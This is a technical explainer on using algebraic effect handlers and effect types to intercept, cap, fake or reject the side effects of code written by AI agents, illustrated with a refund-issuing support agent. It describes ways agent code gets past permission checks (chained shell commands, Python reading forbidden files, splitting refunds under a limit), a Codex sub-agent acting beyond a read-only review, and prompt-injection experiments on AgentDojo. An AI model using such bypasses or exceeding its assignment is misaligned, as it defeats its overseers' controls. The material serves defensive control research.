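# Algebraic effect handlers as interception points for the side effects of AI agents

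## What an effect handler is and how a request reaches it

An effect handler is a programming-language construct that gives one piece of code control over what another piece does to the outside world. A programmer wraps the second piece in the handler. When the wrapped code requests an outside action, such as writing a file, it pauses, and the handler receives the request along with a way to resume the code. Mathematicians and language designers developed the idea between 2001 and 2013, mainly as a way to structure programs. Since 2025, a few researchers have applied it to programs built around language models. An AI agent's overseer, meaning the person or organisation that sets the policy on what the agent may do, could also use the pause to record, fake or cap an action, or to hold it until somebody approves.

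### Side effects, and agents that write code

A side effect is anything a program does besides computing a value. Adding up three refunds is pure computation; paying them is a side effect. Bauer (2018), in *What is algebraic about algebraic effects and handlers?*, draws the line in the same place: a pure computation finishes and returns a value, while an effectful one performs an operation on its environment, such as printing to the screen or changing a memory cell. (He sets aside programs that never finish.)

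An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. Usually, the model requests one tool at a time, and the program runs the tool and returns the result before the model requests the next. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* points out that every intermediate result then passes through the model (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools). This could add 50,000 tokens for the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting, and models can make mistakes when they copy data between calls. The article proposes presenting the tools as functions and letting the model write a program that calls them. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* reports that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they write code this way. It suggests this may be because models have seen a huge amount of real code in training but only a small set of contrived tool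 calls.

Agent code is code that a language model writes and a computer runs to carry out a task. When the model instead makes one tool call at a time, the surrounding program gets control back before each action and can check it. But a script may take forty actions before it returns a result, some of them inside a loop whose length nobody knew beforehand. To check these actions, the overseer needs something that pauses the script before each one.

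### From exceptions to handlers

Most programming languages already provide part of what an effect handler does, through exception handling. When code cannot go on, say because a file is missing, it raises an exception. The runtime, the software that executes the program, stops running the code at that line, searches outward through the enclosing blocks for a matching exception handler, and runs that handler. Control never returns to the line that raised the exception.

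An effect handler works like an exception handler, except that it also receives the rest of the paused program, called the continuation, and can resume it. *Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013) treats ordinary exceptions as a special case, in which raising an exception is an operation with no possible answer. The handler for an exception does receive a continuation in principle, but it can never resume it because no value exists to pass in.

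A small customer-support program will serve to make this concrete. It reads a ticket, requests refunds of $40, $600 and $35 in that order, and sends the customer one mail. The people who run the system have declared three operations. An operation is a typed name for one kind of action that code may request:

```
operation read_ticket(id)             answer: the ticket
operation refund(order, cents)        answer: "paid" or "declined"
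operation send_mail(address, text)    answer: nothing
```

The declarations fix what goes in and what comes back. They contain no code for moving money or sending anything. The language model then writes the program:

```
t  = read_ticket(881)
r1 = refund(t.order_a, 4000)      # $40
r2 = refund(t.order_b, 60000)     # $600
r3 = refund(t.order_c, 3500)      # $35
send_mail(t.customer, summary(r1, r2, r3))
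```

Each use of an operation by running code, with its arguments, is a request, so this program makes five. (Programming papers say that the code "performs" the operation.) Around it the overseer places a handler, which consists of clauses, one for each operation it covers. This one has a clause for refunds and pays nothing above $100:

```
handler small_refunds
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        if cents <= 10000
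        then k(refund(order, cents))
        else k("declined")
    return v -> v
```

### One refund request, step by step

When the program requests the $600 refund, the $40 refund has already gone out. The program pauses in the middle of the third line, before `r2` has a value. It still has to store the answer in `r2`, request the $35 refund, write the summary and send the mail. The runtime packages these remaining steps as a function that takes one argument, the answer to the refund request. This function is the continuation, named `k` in the handler above.

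The runtime then looks for a handler, starting with the one nearest to the paused line and moving outward. *No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers* (Kammar and Pretnar, 2016) compares requests to signals that travel outward until they meet a matching clause. A handler that covers only `send_mail` has no clause for refunds, so a refund request goes past it. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) implements the same search in ordinary Python. Wang's runtime keeps a stack of active handlers and gives each request to the topmost one that lists the operation.

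In the support program, the search ends at `small_refunds`. Its refund clause then runs with the order number, the figure 60000 and the continuation `k` as inputs. The programmer can make the clause do anything, but three actions cover most of what an overseer might want.

A handler clause resumes the program by calling the continuation with a result, and the program continues as if the operation had returned that result. The clause above calls `k("declined")`, so the agent code finds "declined" in `r2`, requests the $35 refund next, and mails the customer a summary that includes one refusal. No money moved for the second order, and the agent code cannot tell whether the payment system or the handler refused the refund. A clause can also resume with a false "paid". *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a programming language for agent systems, has a dry-run handler of this kind. It catches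 the request to apply a patch to a code repository and resumes immediately without applying it, so the workflow runs to its end and the files stay unchanged.

A clause forwards an operation by requesting it again, so that the next handler outward receives it. The `refund` clause does this with the $40 and $35 refunds. When the inner `refund(order, cents)` returns an answer, `k` passes it to the agent code.

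The clause may also abandon the program by never calling `k`. The clause's value then becomes the result of the whole wrapped computation. Tan and colleagues give this its own keyword, `finish`, alongside `resume`. If `small_refunds` had abandoned the program at the $600 request, the $35 refund would never have come up and the customer would have received no mail. The $40 would still be gone, because abandoning a program does not undo what it has already done. An overseer who abandons a program out of caution may therefore leave a job half done.

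A request that no handler has a clause for goes to the host, the trusted program that surrounds the agent code and carries out such requests. In Eff, the first language designed around handlers, unanswered requests travel to the top level, where built-in code does the real reading and writing (Bauer and Pretnar, 2012, *Programming with Algebraic Effects and Handlers*). Unlike a handler, the host has no access to the continuation. Bauer describes a barrier between a program and its environment that the continuation does not cross; if it did, a program that had launched missiles could restart from just before the launch. A handler can rerun the support program from the $600 request any number of times, but it cannot undo a payment the host has made. Any check meant to prevent a payment therefore has to run before the request reaches the host.

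### The rule

The whole mechanism fits into one reduction rule, a statement of what a running program turns into at its next step. In a notation close to Bauer's, with `h` for the handler, `op` for an operation, `p` for its arguments and `rest(x)` for what the program does once it has the answer `x`:

```
with h handle (do x <- op(p) in rest(x))
      becomes
clause_op(p, k)      where  k = (x -> with h handle rest(x))
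```

If code inside a handler `h` requests `op`, and `h` has a clause for `op`, the clause runs in place of the code. It gets the arguments and a function `k`. Calling `k` with an answer runs the rest of the program on that answer, again inside `h`.

Two more rules complete the picture. When the wrapped code finishes with a value, the handler's return clause runs on that value (in `small_refunds` it hands the value back unchanged). And when `h` has no clause for the operation, the request moves outward while `h` stays wrapped around the remainder:

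```
with h handle (do x <- op(p) in rest(x))
      becomes
do x <- op(p) in (with h handle rest(x))
```

This is why `read_ticket` can pass through `small_refunds` without the handler losing its hold on the refunds that follow. For the $600 request the first rule gives

```
with small_refunds handle (do r2 <- refund(order_b, 60000) in rest(r2))
      becomes   k("declined")
      becomes   with small_refunds handle rest("declined")
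```

and the $35 refund, which sits inside `rest`, meets the handler in its turn.

The rule applies the handler to the rest of the program but not to the clause. As Plotkin and Pretnar explain, the handler does not catch operations that the clause triggers, though an enclosing handler may. Forwarding depends on this, because if `small_refunds` also applied to its own clause, the refund request inside that clause would come back to the same clause, and the program would loop forever on the first $40 refund.

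*Fibred Computational Effects* (2017) describes handling as walking through the program and replacing each operation with a user-defined term. Because the program branches, this walk follows a tree, with one branch for each answer an operation could receive. For example, what the support program does after the second refund may depend on whether the answer was "paid" or "declined".

### Deep and shallow, one-shot and multi-shot

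A handler that follows the rule above is deep, meaning that the continuation it passes to the clause is already wrapped in the handler. A shallow handler passes only `rest(x)`, without the handler around it, so the clause must reinstall the handler for it to receive later requests.

An example from Plotkin and Pretnar shows how a deep handler works. A program reads a memory location twice and adds the two readings. The handler returns 20 for every read, whatever the memory holds, so the sum is 40. A shallow handler with the same clause would have supplied only the first 20. In the support program, a shallow `small_refunds` whose clause did not wrap the remainder in the handler again would check the $40 refund but miss the $600 one. Shallow handlers are useful when, for instance, the policy should change after each request, but for an overseer a deep handler is safer because no one has to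 remember to renew it.

Handlers also differ in how often they may call `k`. A handler may call a one-shot continuation at most once and a multi-shot continuation any number of times. The theory has allowed multi-shot continuations from the start. Plotkin and Pretnar use them in a handler that explores every path of a program. Each time the program chooses between two branches, the handler's clause runs the continuation for one branch, then for the other, and joins the two lists of results.

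An overseer could do the same with the $600 refund, resuming once with "paid" and once with "declined" to compare the mails the agent code writes in each case. This experiment is fairly useful and takes little effort if an outer handler fakes all the remaining actions. If the later requests reach the real host, the customer gets the $35 twice and two contradictory mails. Wang uses one-shot handlers in the body of his paper and covers multi-shot handlers in an appendix. Logging, faking, capping and holding for approval each need only one resumption. Languages differ in which kind of handler they permit.

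### The effect row

Everything so far happens while the program runs. Some languages also let an overseer find out something beforehand, from the types. An ordinary function type gives what goes in and what comes out. An effect row is a further part of the type, which lists the operations the function may leave unhandled. The support program on its own has the row

```
[read_ticket, refund, send_mail]
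```

Wrapping the code in a handler that answers every refund request with a false "paid" removes `refund` from the row, because no refund request can now get past the handler. Wrapping it in `small_refunds` leaves `refund` in the row, because that handler's clause forwards some of the requests it receives. Kammar and Pretnar's typing rule covers both cases by requiring the new row to include every operation that the clauses themselves request and every operation that the handler does not cover.

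They also prove, with a machine-checked proof, that a well-typed computation in their small language can always take another step unless it has returned a value or is requesting an operation listed in its row. A computation with an empty row therefore never gets stuck on a request that no handler answers. This guarantee holds for a language in which requests are the only way to cause a side effect, which is not true by default of a general-purpose language with file and network libraries.

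A row is a coarse upper bound. It doesn't include amounts, so a $40 refund and a $600 refund look the same, and it doesn't record order. Tan and colleagues object that a row also omits an operation once a handler has answered it. A reviewing agent that should only read could therefore start requesting writes under a dry-run handler without changing its row. The objection is a good one for anyone who cares what agent code attempts as well as what it achieves. To address it, their language keeps a separate, ordered summary of every request, including the handled ones, and checks rules such as "approval before any write" against that summary.

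Handlers work without types that track side effects. The types in the first version of Eff did not record side effects, and Wang's Python has no effect rows either. In such languages, the overseer can still intercept a request at run time but cannot reject a program before it starts.

### Where the idea came from, and what "algebraic" means

Many side effects can be described the way algebra describes addition, by naming some operations and writing down the equations they satisfy. Bauer credits this original insight to Gordon Plotkin and John Power, in papers of 2001 and 2003. For a single memory cell, the operations are `get` and `put`. Under one equation, storing a value and then storing another is the same as storing only the second. Under another, two reads in a row return the same value. Printing and reading text need operations but no equations.

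Operations of this kind are called "algebraic" largely because they commute with the code around them. Choosing between two computations and then carrying on is the same as choosing between two longer computations, each of which includes the code that follows. Raising an exception also has this property, trivially, since nothing after it runs. Catching an exception does not, as Plotkin and Pretnar show with a two-step program. The first step returns 5, the second raises an exception, and the handler turns that exception into 10. If the handler encloses only the first step, the exception escapes, but if it encloses both, the result is 10.

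So catching an exception could not be treated as another operation, and for some years the algebraic account had no place for it. Plotkin and Pretnar solved this in a 2009 conference paper, and then in the full version of 2013, by treating a handler as a new interpretation of the operations inside it. The same approach gave handlers for every other algebraic effect. Two of their examples already resemble policies. One handler lets a program print up to a fixed number of characters, then discards the rest while the program keeps running. Another, for a calculus of communicating processes, blocks every action that has a given name. Bauer and Pretnar built the programming language Eff on the same theory. Wang, writing in 2025, knew of no earlier attempt to use handlers for scripts that call language models.

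An overseer needs almost none of the algebra, but does need the lesson of the two-step program, that a handler intercepts only requests made by the code it wraps. A refund handler wrapped around only the first two lines of the support program does not intercept the $600 request. Strictly, a handler is correct only if its clauses respect the algebra's equations, and Plotkin and Pretnar show that no general procedure can always decide whether they do. Bauer reported in 2018 that existing languages largely ignore the equations. He thought this was not as bad as it sounds, because programmers often want handlers that break them. For example, the equations for a memory cell treat storing one value and then another as equal to storing only the second. A logging handler breaks this rule by recording both stores, as an auditor would want.

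## Deciding which operations agent code may request

A handler clause has only an operation's arguments to go on, apart from what it has stored from earlier requests or looks up for itself. Whoever declares the operations therefore also decides which rules a handler can apply. The $600 refund in the support program could reach a handler in any of these forms:

```
run_shell("curl https://pay.example/refunds -d 'order=2207&amount=60000'")
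http_request("https://pay.example/refunds", "order=2207&amount=60000")
refund(order_b, 60000)
```

Each line moves the same money, and the overseer has the same rule for all of them: no refund above $100.

### One refund at three levels

With `run_shell`, the handler gets a single string. It can log the string, count commands, refuse them all, or hold each one for a person to review. To apply the refund rule, it would have to work out from the text that the command pays a refund, and how much. That is feasible for the command above, but agent code can also write the request into a file and run the file, and then the string doesn't contain the amount.

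Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) point out in *Language-Based Agent Control* that an agent's file permissions can be bypassed. They cite a March 2026 bug report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was checking only the first command in a chain joined by `&&` against its list of forbidden commands. A one-line Python program started from the shell can also read a forbidden file, because the check covers shell commands, not what Python does.

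With `http_request`, the handler can restrict which hosts the program contacts and limit the number and size of its requests. It can also enforce the refund rule, but it has to parse the address and the body the way the payment service does. Someone has to find out whether the amount is in cents or dollars, whether a missing amount means a full refund, and whether another address on the same service pays refunds in bulk. They have to check again whenever the service changes its interface.

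The rule for `refund` is one comparison, `cents <= 10000`, but the request doesn't show whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, or whether this is the sixth $100 refund on the same order. A stricter type for `order` solves the first problem, and a handler that keeps a running total solves the second.

The level also matters to people who approve requests. "Refund $600 on order 2207" takes a few seconds to judge. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code users instead see one long command that changes directory, edits a timeout in a configuration file, runs a test script and redirects the output to a dated log. These users usually have a rule about files in mind, such as letting the agent modify anything in one directory.

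### From the overseer's rules to declarations

An overseer can start by listing every way the program interacts with the outside world, including operations that only read. For the support program these are the ticket database, the payment service and the mail server, and perhaps also the clock, a log file and a language model. Some are easy to miss. Tan and colleagues recount a user's bug report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a sub-agent assigned a read-only review called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The repository's files had not changed, so an overseer who had listed only those files would have missed the sub-agent's actions.

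The next step is to write the rules in ordinary words and define the operations at the same level of abstraction. "No refund above $100" and "mail only the customer who opened the ticket" refer to refunds, amounts, mail and customers, so these should appear as operations and arguments. A rule about directories requires file operations. If no rule distinguishes two actions, one operation can cover both.

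Argument types can then enforce part of the policy. `small_refunds` only checks that `cents` is at most 10000, so it allows a request for minus 60000 cents. A type that allows only positive amounts prevents this. Agent code can also make up an `order` if it is a plain number. Making `order` a value that only `read_ticket` can produce limits agent code to refunding orders from tickets it has read.

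If a program is to detect a refusal and carry on, the operation's result type must include a value for refusal. As first declared, `send_mail` returns no value, so a handler that blocks a mail must either resume the agent code as though the mail had gone out or abandon the program. The typing rules in ETAS, Tan and colleagues' language, distinguish the two options. A handler clause that resumes must supply a value of the operation's result type, while one that ends the wrapped block must supply a value of the type the whole block returns. In their example, an approval request occurs inside a block that returns text, so the clause can resume with `true` or end the block with "denied".

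*Error handling with abilities*, in the documentation of the functional language Unison, describes the same choice for ordinary errors and says that programmers often convert between failures that the code receives as data and failures that stop the computation. Returning a refusal as data usually suits agent code better, because the script can still finish the other refunds.

It helps to keep "denied" (by policy) apart from "declined" (by the payment system), so that the agent code doesn't keep retrying a refund the overseer will never allow. The drawback is that agent code can then probe for the limit and split a large refund to stay under it. An overseer who worries about this can still resume with "declined". The amended declarations are:

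```
operation read_ticket(id)             answer: the ticket, or "denied"
operation refund(order, cents)        answer: "paid", "declined" or "denied"
operation send_mail(customer, text)   answer: "sent" or "denied"
operation complete(prompt)            answer: a text, or "denied"
```

The last of these is a call to a language model. If `summary(r1, r2, r3)` in the support program calls a model to write the mail, it has side effects even though it looks like pure computation. The call may send the customer's details to another company, costs money, and can return different text each time, and an overseer may want rules about all of that. Wang declares two operations for such calls, `complete(prompt)` for free text and `parse(prompt, schema)` for an answer in a fixed structure. A handler can then replay recorded answers instead of calling the model, with no change to the script.

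Tan and colleagues used the same technique to test part of Nomo, a coding agent they wrote in ETAS. In ten scripted scenarios, local handlers answered all 19 requests, 12 of them meant for the model. The agent behaved correctly in every scenario, including the six where it should refuse. These tests check the agent's control logic, but they can't show how a real model would have replied.

*λ_A* (2026), a typed calculus for composing agents, also treats model calls and tool calls as side effects but puts both under one label, `IO`. A rule that permits model calls but forbids tool calls would need a separate label for each.

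### Many narrow operations or a few broad ones

Somebody has to write and maintain host code for each narrow operation, and agent code can't do anything that nobody foresaw, whereas `http_request` works even with services nobody planned for. The number of operations may matter less when the model writes code, if Cloudflare is right that agents can then handle more tools.

An operation that combines several steps can also be too restrictive. Zhou and colleagues describe a literature-search agent that may add an entry to a bibliography file only if it comes from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. A safe but clumsy design gives the agent a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it to the file. To find the earliest paper on a topic, the model has to read the entries one by one, because code cannot sort them before the tool writes them to the file. Separate operations for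 searching, fetching and appending solve this problem, but they require a guarantee that agent code appends only what it fetched.

Mixing specific and general operations can let agent code bypass a rule. If the overseer declares `refund` but keeps `http_request` for everything else, agent code can issue a refund through `http_request` without triggering the $100 rule. The rule works only if agent code can't reach the payment service through any other operation. So the handler for `http_request` has to refuse requests to the payment host, and the overseer probably has to remove `run_shell`, which can reach almost anything.

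The levels can also be layered. In Wang's scripts, a handler answers an application-level operation such as `get_topics` by requesting `parse`, which an outer handler sends to the model. A refund handler could likewise turn each permitted refund into an `http_request` for an outer handler to check against a list of hosts. The agent code would have only `refund` in its row. For a support agent, I expect narrow operations to be worthwhile for moving money and sending messages, and a few broad ones to be enough for reading.

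### Rejecting a program before it runs

Once the operations have names, a compiler can compare a program's effect row with the overseer's list before anything happens. Suppose the overseer allows the four operations above and the model adds a line that requests `delete_account`:

```
allowed row     [read_ticket, refund, send_mail, complete]
program's row   [read_ticket, refund, send_mail, complete, delete_account]
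```

The program's row is not a subset of the allowed row, so the compiler rejects the program before it can issue any refund. A handler that stopped the program at `delete_account` might do so only after the $40 refund had gone out.

Unison writes the row in braces inside a function's type, as in `I ->{A1,A2} O`, and calls its members "abilities". According to Unison's *Abilities and ability handlers*, a function may call code that needs an ability only where a handler or the function's own signature provides it. In an example from *Using abilities part 2*, a function with empty braces calls another that may abort, and the compiler rejects it with an error that names the missing `Abort` ability. A model can use such an error to identify which request to remove.

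In *Koka*, Leijen (2014) distinguishes closed rows, which list everything a function may do, from open rows, which end in a variable that stands for any further effects. A programmer can rule out a particular effect only by writing a closed row of the permitted ones. Leijen considers this a drawback because it is less modular, but it is the right default for an overseer, since a newly declared operation stays forbidden until somebody adds it to the row.

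Agent code can't get around the check by passing a request to a helper function. `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list, has the effects of the function it applies, so a program that maps `refund` over a list of orders still has `refund` in its effect row.

Broad labels are as unhelpful here as they are in a handler. In 2014, Koka gave any function that did input or output the effect `io`, so a row could not have distinguished printing a line from sending money. In *The Koka Programming Language* (Leijen, 2024), printing has its own effect, `console`.

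The check rejects some harmless programs, because a forbidden request counts even in a branch that never runs. It also accepts the $600 refund, so the handler or the host has to check amounts. In ETAS, the host checks the actual arguments and the history of the run before it carries out a request. The published tests of ETAS's checks cover only six programs. The compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four faulty ones. These results confirm that the compiler follows its rules on those six programs, but they don't measure how often programs written by a model would fail.

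### Language-Based Agent Control

Zhou and colleagues tried rejection before execution on programs written by models. They call their approach language-based agent control and their implementation ELBA. ELBA uses Haskell, whose types already separate pure computation from side effects. It restricts side effects through types and abstract data rather than effect handlers, so no handler receives a request together with a continuation. Odersky and colleagues do something related in Scala by tracking capabilities.

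A developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and the definitions that the generated code may use. The call also has an expected result type, which Haskell can often infer from the surrounding program. ELBA asks the model for a Haskell program of that type, checks it, and runs it only if it passes. If the program fails the check, the model gets the type error and tries again.

If the expected type is `Int`, the program can compute a whole number and do nothing else. Suppose a user asks an AI calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may well write that program, but the call that deletes files has the effect `IO`, so the whole program has that effect too and fails the type check.

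The bibliography agent's developer defines a custom effect type, `BibIO`, with three operations: search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. Haskell's ordinary file-writing function belongs to `IO`, so a `BibIO` program can't use it. `BibIO` alone would still let the agent append an entry it had invented, so the library gives fetched entries the type `Trusted Bib` and hides the constructor, the function that creates such values. Generated code can sort and filter these entries but can't make or alter one, and the append operation accepts only `Trusted Bib` values. An effect row could restrict the agent's operations as `BibIO` does, but controlling where the data comes from would still require an abstract type like `Trusted Bib`.

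In 100 citation-writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or DOI (a publication's identifier). An ordinary tool-calling agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. It wrote its citations from search results and memory, so the comparison tests the source of data as much as the type system.

Generated code may call `agent` again, for example to look at the first search result before deciding what to do next. Because this call is inside a `BibIO` program, Haskell infers `BibIO` for the subagent too. The parent can give a subagent a stricter type, such as one with no side effects, but not `IO`.

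Zhou and colleagues also prove that adding `agent` calls to a language preserves every guarantee its type system makes for all well-typed programs. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer's type and evaluates it. It treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the result holds whatever the model returns. The guarantees are still limited by the host language. Standard Haskell has a few features that let code with side effects pass as pure, so the developer has to restrict generated code to Safe Haskell, a subset that excludes them.

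The largest experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Its Slack suite pairs 21 user tasks with five injection tasks, for 105 pairs. Zhou and colleagues used an existing Haskell library, LIO, for the policies. LIO labels data by source and blocks actions that the labels don't permit. They compared ELBA with CaMeL, a system that generates its whole program before it reads any untrusted data. The table gives the tasks completed, with ELBA first and CaMeL second. The last three columns are different styles of attack.

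| Model | Policies | No attack (of 21) | Direct (of 105) | Important instructions (of 105) | Tool instructions (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | on | 10 / 5 | 52 / 24 | 51 / 23 | 50 / 22 |
| Opus 4.8 | on | 9 / 6 | 49 / 30 | 47 / 29 | 45 / 30 |
| GPT 5.4 | on | 10 / 5 | 51 / 23 | 48 / 26 | 49 / 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | on | 8 / 4 | 43 / 25 | 46 / 23 | 40 / 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | off | 18 / 15 | 88 / 69 | 84 / 69 | 92 / 73 |
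| Opus 4.8 | off | 16 / 16 | 93 / 78 | 90 / 82 | 92 / 82 |
| GPT 5.4 | off | 16 / 17 | 84 / 82 | 80 / 82 | 79 / 84 |
| Sonnet 5 | off | 14 / 13 | 78 / 56 | 78 / 58 | 79 / 55 |

With policies on, ELBA completed up to about twice as many tasks as CaMeL but took roughly three times as long, mainly because it calls the model again as data comes in. The policies substantially reduced the number of tasks completed in both systems. With no attacker present, Opus 4.7 in ELBA completed 18 tasks without policies and 10 with them.

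These runs can't show whether the policies add any security, because every model resisted every attack even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent's input contained an injection, they replaced the subagent's whole prompt with that input, so that it followed the attacker's instructions. Each model went through the 105 pairs seven times, for 735 runs per setting.

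| Model | Injections resisted, policies off | Injections resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The perfect score includes a manual correction. AgentDojo counted an injection as successful in 29 of 2,940 runs because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that no data had leaked and none of their rules had failed.

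This result depends on both LIO, which applies its rules while the program runs, and the type checker, which makes sure that generated code can act only through LIO. In the experiment, rejecting programs before execution added little overhead. The models needed 0.13 retries per run on average, which took 3.4% of the time, and a model used up its retries without producing a well-typed program in only 7 of 2,688 runs. A retry is also safe, because a program that fails the type check has not yet made any tool call. ELBA does not retry after a run-time error, when some of the program's actions may already have gone through.

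## Choosing a language: Eff, Koka, Unison and OCaml 5 compared

ELBA rejects bad programs before they run, but it gives the overseer no handler that could pause a running program and decide on a request. Eff, Koka, Unison and OCaml 5 all have handlers built in. They differ in whether they can also reject a program beforehand, and in how much of their own input and output a handler can intercept. (Python has handler libraries too, but without the type checks.)

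### The same handler in each language

The handler below logs every refund request and forwards it. This is the Koka version, which starts by declaring the operation:

```
effect refund
  ctl refund( order : string, cents : int ) : string

fun log-refunds( agent )
  with ctl refund(order, cents)
    println("refund " ++ order ++ " " ++ cents.show)
    resume(refund(order, cents))
  agent()
```

`with` installs the handler around the rest of the function body, so `agent()` runs the agent code inside it. `ctl` opens a clause, and `resume` is the continuation. The inner call to `refund` forwards the request.

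Koka also has `fun` clauses, which resume automatically with the value they return and would be enough for logging. A `final ctl` clause never resumes. Someone reviewing a policy can therefore tell from the keyword which clauses can end the agent's program.

The Unison version follows the pattern in Unison's *Writing your own abilities*:

```
ability Refunds where
  refund : Text -> Nat ->{Refunds} Text

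logRefunds : '{g, Refunds} r ->{g, Refunds, IO, Exception} r
logRefunds agent =
  use Text ++
  impl : Request {Refunds} r ->{g, Refunds, IO, Exception} r
  impl = cases
    { result } -> result
    { Refunds.refund order cents -> resume } ->
      printLine ("refund " ++ order ++ " " ++ Nat.toText cents)
      answer = Refunds.refund order cents
      handle resume answer with impl
  handle agent() with impl
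```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, so agent code can't request a refund of minus 60000 cents.

Unison's handlers are shallow, so the second-to-last line has to reinstall the handler with `handle ... with impl`. If a programmer writes only `resume answer`, the handler logs just the first refund. The type checker usually catches this mistake because the rest of the program still requests refunds and nothing handles them, but it can't here because a handler that forwards refunds already runs where an outer refund handler is available. A forwarding handler in Unison therefore needs a test with at least two requests.

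OCaml has had handlers since version 5.0. The syntax below dates from 5.3 and comes from the manual's chapter on effects, in OCaml's *Language extensions*:

```
open Effect
open Effect.Deep

type _ Effect.t += Refund : string * int -> string t

let log_refunds agent =
  try agent () with
  | effect (Refund (order, cents)), k ->
      Printf.printf "refund %s %d\n" order cents;
      continue k (perform (Refund (order, cents)))
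```

In their 2012 paper, Bauer and Pretnar wrote an Eff operation as `e#op`. Eff has since moved to a notation close to OCaml's, as an example in the encyclopedia entry *Eff (programming language)* shows. In that notation the handler is:

```
effect Refund : string * int -> string;;

let log_refunds = handler
  | effect (Refund (order, cents)) k ->
      perform (Print ("refund " ^ order ^ " " ^ string_of_int cents));
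      continue k (perform (Refund (order, cents)));;

with log_refunds handle agent ();;
```

Handlers in Koka and Eff are deep, as are OCaml's when written this way, so none of these three versions has to reinstall itself.

### What the types show

The types of the four handlers differ far more than their code:

```
Koka      (agent : () -> <refund,refund,console|e> a) -> <refund,console|e> a
Unison    '{g, Refunds} r ->{g, Refunds, IO, Exception} r
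OCaml     (unit -> 'a) -> 'a
Eff       'a => 'a
```

In the Koka type, the row is in angle brackets and `e` stands for any further effects. Leijen's rows may contain the same label twice, and the agent's row contains `refund` twice because the agent code runs inside two refund handlers, this one and the next one outward. The row on the right still contains `refund` because the handler forwards refunds, and `console` because it prints. The Unison type gives much the same information. The OCaml type shows only that the handler takes a program and returns a result of the type the program returns, so a handler that paid every refund twice and then deleted a file would have the same type.

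Sivaramakrishnan, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrofitting Effect Handlers onto OCaml*, left static checking of effects to future work. According to a forum post, *OCaml 5 Effects syntax*, the feature was experimental in 5.0 partly to leave time to explore a typed design. The compiler still doesn't check whether a program handles all its operations, according to the current manual.

The same manual groups Eff with Koka as a language that does check this, but Eff's own README describes its types as carrying no information about side effects, according to the copy at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. This agrees with the 2012 paper. Eff's developers are the better authority, so an overseer shouldn't count on Eff to reject a program based on its operations.

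Types in Koka and Unison list effects or abilities rather than individual operations, and one effect or ability may group several operations. If the overseer declares one ability called `Support` with operations for tickets, refunds and mail, the type of a program that only reads tickets lists the same ability as the type of one that pays refunds. To get rows as fine-grained as those in the previous section, the overseer has to declare a separate effect or ability for each operation.

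According to Unison's language reference, the plain arrow in `Text -> Nat` stands for a function with some set of abilities, possibly empty. Only `Text ->{} Nat` specifies a pure function, one with no abilities, so an overseer should always write the braces.

Unison's *FAQ's for abilities* adds that a function can't require the same ability twice, even with different type parameters. A function therefore couldn't require both `Refunds Dollars` and `Refunds Euros`. The currency would have to be an argument, or each currency would need its own ability.

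### Requests that no handler answers

If the overseer forgets to write a handler for `send_mail`, the support program doesn't start in Koka or Unison, because the unhandled operation remains in the program's type. According to Unison's guide, its `run` command accepts only programs whose remaining abilities are `IO` and `Exception`.

The OCaml program does start. It pays the $40 and the $35, then raises `Effect.Unhandled` at the line that requests the mail, so the customer gets two refunds and no message. The exception arises inside the agent code, so that code can catch it and carry on, for instance with the catch-all clause programmers often put around unreliable calls. The overseer may then never learn that the program requested the mail, though this isn't a security hole, because the mail still doesn't go out.

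To prevent this, the overseer can add an outermost handler that matches any operation. The handler logs the request and calls `discontinue`, which raises an exception at the paused line instead of returning a result. This works for every operation because `discontinue` doesn't need a value of the operation's result type.

An OCaml request can also go unhandled when a suitable handler is in place. If a C library calls back into OCaml code and that code requests a refund, the request can't cross the C part of the stack, and OCaml raises an exception. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues chose not to support this case because a continuation that includes C code is hard to manage. OCaml raises the same exception when a signal handler or a finaliser (cleanup code that runs when the program discards an object) requests an operation. In all these cases the refund fails, which is a reliability problem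 for the overseer but loses no money.

In Eff, the operation's default code runs if it has any; otherwise the program fails at run time.

### Resuming never, once or several times

OCaml's continuations are one-shot, so resuming one a second time raises `Continuation_already_resumed`. The OCaml manual gives three reasons for this limit. Concurrent programming, the main purpose of OCaml's effect handlers, almost never needs a second resumption. One-shot continuations also have less overhead, because the runtime doesn't have to copy the stack. Finally, OCaml programs often hold open files and network sockets, and a second run of the same continuation could try to use a file that the first run had already closed.

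Eff, Koka and Unison let a handler clause resume several times, so the overseer can resume the $600 refund once with "paid" and once with "declined". In OCaml, the overseer would have to run the whole program twice, with handlers that fake every action and answer the $600 refund differently in each run.

An OCaml handler must also resume every continuation at least once, though nothing checks this. If a clause abandons the paused program by dropping `k`, its memory stays allocated and its files stay open. To stop a program, an overseer should therefore use `discontinue`, which lets the agent code's cleanup blocks run. A programmer can attach a finaliser to each continuation to do this automatically, but Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues found that this slowed one benchmark by a factor of 4.1 and another by a factor of 2.1.

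### Which built-in actions a handler can intercept

Agent code may try to call the language's own functions for printing, files and the network, as well as the operations the overseer declared. In three of the four languages, calls to the language's own functions don't reach any handler.

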